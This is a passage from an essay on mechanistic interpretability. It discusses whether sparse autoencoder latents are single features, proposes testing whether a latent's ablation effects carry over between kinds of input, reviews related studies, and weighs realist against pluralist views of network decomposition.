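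Larger networks need a measure of error. If d(x) is the actual change in the output for input x, and p(x) is the predicted change, we could calculate this over all inputs of kind B:

error = Σ‖p(x) − d(x)‖² ÷ Σ‖d(x)‖²

The error is 0 if every prediction is perfect, and 1 if we always predict no change. We should compare the error on inputs of kind B with the error on new inputs of kind A, because some units have effects that are hard to predict even within one kind. If the two errors are similar, the unit's effects are projectible from A to B.

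The experiment also needs a control that uses random directions of the same size, because a network may react to any disturbance in much the same way. If predictions about random directions carried over from A to B just as well, success with the real unit would be very weak evidence that it is one feature. Shi and colleagues report a similar problem with several standard evaluations, on which autoencoders whose directions hardly moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones.

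### Studies that come close

No published study seems to have run exactly this experiment. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It took latents from three autoencoders for the language model Gemma 2 2B, removed each one in many contexts, and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. If a latent always had the same effect, these changes would point in the same direction, but this was true of few latents.

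Hoang and colleagues also check whether a latent's effects form a few separate clusters. We would expect a latent that responds to dogs or cars to produce such clusters if the model treated dogs and cars differently. But they grouped contexts by task, not by the disjuncts in a latent's description, and they looked for patterns in all the effects instead of using some effects to predict others.

Their results also show why a failed prediction needn't mean that a unit has several functions. In one task, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copy the word that followed it. A latent that helps with copying should raise the score of "enlarged" in one prompt and of some other word in the next. The prediction that removing this latent lowers the score of "enlarged" will therefore fail on the next prompt, but the prediction that removing it lowers the score of whatever word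 the model should copy might hold. Hoang and colleagues found that latents involved in such operations mostly had scattered effects, while latents tied to facts, such as which country a city is in, more often had effects along a few directions.

Latents with scattered effects can still matter a lot. In another task, the model had to learn from examples which label went with which words. Removing nine latents together cut its accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine random latents with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. So the experiment has to state its predictions in the right terms. This brings back some of Goodman's problem, since a sufficiently contrived rule could fit almost any set of effects. Fixing the rule before looking at kind B makes it much harder to contrive one that fits.

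*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) studies latents in GPT-2 that each respond mainly to one name. When the correct name was the one a latent responds to, removing that latent reduced the name's lead over the other name in the sentence by 0.67 points on average. Removing it had almost no effect on other prompts, which is unsurprising because removing a latent that is barely active changes very little. The results held on prompts set aside for testing, so the predictions carried over to new prompts of the same kind.

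*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tests whether the effect of removing a latent carries over from one autoencoder to another. Li trained several autoencoders on the same layer of an image model, from different random starts, and paired the latents whose directions were most alike. A pair passed if removing one latent changed the model's output in nearly the same way as removing the other. The squared difference between the two changes had to be at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model and layer. None passed when Li shuffled the pairs or used an autoencoder with random directions.

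So some latents have effects that don't depend on one particular training run, but many have no counterpart in another run. Li's error measure has the same form as the one above, and researchers could adapt the test by calculating the error separately for images of dogs and images of cars. A pair of latents that agreed on dogs but not on cars would suggest that the label "dog or car" had hidden a difference.

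*Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) also treats stability as a sign of a good unit. Across 40 combinations of dataset, model and autoencoder, more stable units tended to be more monosemantic (correlation 0.71). But combinations of units matched human categories considerably better than the best single units. A unit can therefore be stable without matching any category that people use.

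### Six cases

The table below applies four tests to examples from earlier sections. It leaves out the short-description test because every example has a short description. Most answers are estimates, since researchers have not run the experiments that would settle them.

| Case | Are the instances alike? | Do they have the same later effects? | Does dividing them explain more? | Does one predict the other? |
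|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left and right dog heads | Yes as animals, less so in outline | Probably | Not for naming breeds | Probably, for naming breeds |
| Cat faces and car fronts | Perhaps, as V shapes | Unknown | Yes, for telling cats from cars | Perhaps, for anything that depends on shape |
| The "John" neuron | Only in the word that comes next | Yes, on the next word | Not for the next word | Yes, for the next word |
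| "iy", "diy", "do it yourself" | Only neighbours in the chain | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| San Francisco latent | Yes | Unknown | Depends on the question | Probably, for facts about the whole city |
| Clock and pizza | Yes, both add the same numbers | Same answers, different scores | Yes, for predicting scores | Yes, for the number of circles |

The John neuron, which fires for prompts about a password tool and for prompts about a Gospel, is the clearest case where looking at inputs and looking at effects give different answers. If we want to predict what the model will write next, the effect should count for more, and by that test the neuron is one feature. If we wanted to use the neuron to find text about religion, the difference between the inputs would matter more, because we would also get text about passwords.

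The tests seem to conflict over cats and cars because they concern different parts of the network. If the neuron detects a V shape, its inputs are alike, but InceptionV1 still has to label cats and cars differently. Dividing them therefore helps to explain the network's final answer, but that doesn't show that it helps to explain this neuron.

A larger dictionary divides the San Francisco feature into eleven latents, although it seems unified by the other tests. If the eleven latents had the same effects, they would be like the latents for "the" and "whose", and we should count them as one feature in several pieces. If one affected only answers about bridges and another only answers about restaurants, the finer division would explain more.

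Findings about the number of circles in either the clock or the pizza network hold for the other, but findings about its scores don't. We can count the networks' methods as one or two, depending on which of these facts we want to explain. The "diy" chain is the hardest to judge because the evidence is about how the neuron acquired its responses, not what later layers do with them.

### Is there a single right answer?

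Some researchers expect that better methods will eventually reveal a network's true features. Williams and colleagues quote one survey that describes the aim as finding "the true, disentangled features" and another that uses the phrase "carving neural networks at their joints".

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a network that has learned to generalise contains an implicit explanation of its own behaviour, which they call an ur-explanation. They count a researcher's explanation as faithful if its steps match the network's activations layer by layer, and not just its outputs. An explanation can therefore be right or wrong about the network, which fits our sense that whether a network adds angles or finds midpoints doesn't depend on which description we prefer.

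Matching an explanation to a network's activations requires a mapping between them, because the explanation's steps are stated in terms of things like angles or dogs, while activations are lists of numbers. If any mapping is allowed, a theorem by Sutter and colleagues implies that far too many algorithms will fit. To pick out one explanation, Ayonrinde and Jaburi would have to say which mappings are allowed.

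A researcher who works on sparse autoencoders has argued online against a bolder claim, the "strong feature hypothesis". According to this hypothesis, a network's whole computation consists of operations on directions, each representing a concept that people can understand on its own. If so, a long enough list of features would describe the network completely.

One objection is that a network might contain something like the counter in a computer program that repeats a step ten times. The counter has a definite role, but it doesn't correspond to anything in the input, and we can understand it only by understanding the program. Another objection, which draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that a system can use a rule without any part that represents it. A chess program might always move its knights correctly because of many small circuits, none of which represents the rule. If using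 a rule always required representing it, using that representation would require another, and so on without end.

These objections are compatible with many features being real, and the critic accepts that networks often represent simple properties as directions. But the objections show that a catalogue of features could be accurate and still miss much of what a network does. And if knowledge of how knights move has no vehicle of its own, it makes no sense to ask whether that vehicle carries one feature or several.

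Williams and colleagues are explanatory pluralists, meaning they reject the assumption that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists study organisms, organs, cells and molecules without treating any one level as the only real one. A neuroscientist can treat a neuron's firing as a single event when explaining a reflex, and can also explain the firing itself by the opening and closing of ion channels. Similarly, one San Francisco feature and eleven finer ones could both be correct. Feature splitting is then a problem only if we expect a single correct list of features.

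Pluralism needs a standard for features, or someone could propose "dog head, or any image whose file name ends in 7" and say that it suits their purposes. Williams and colleagues judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. An arbitrary grouping can do well on the examples that researchers used to find it, so they also have to test it on new examples.

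*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* takes a similar approach. It accepts that, in a minimal sense, a network implements any algorithm that some suitable mapping can fit to it, and then considers how well an explanation generalises. We might want the explanation to predict what the network will do on new inputs or after further training. If a child passes an arithmetic test but fails when we vary the questions, we conclude that the test did not measure the ability we had in mind.

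Projectibility matters to a pluralist because researchers can choose whether to study the next word or the facts a model retrieves, but whether results from passwords carry over to Gospels isn't up to them. The file-name grouping would fail for almost any question, because we would learn nothing about the other images in it from experiments on dog heads.

Projectibility won't settle every case. Both algorithms for the XOR network passed every intervention test, and the network has only four possible inputs, so no new input could favour either one. A realist would have to say that one of them is the network's true algorithm even though these tests can't show which. The pluralist's view that both are acceptable seems better here, unless they lead to different predictions about something else, such as what the network would learn next.
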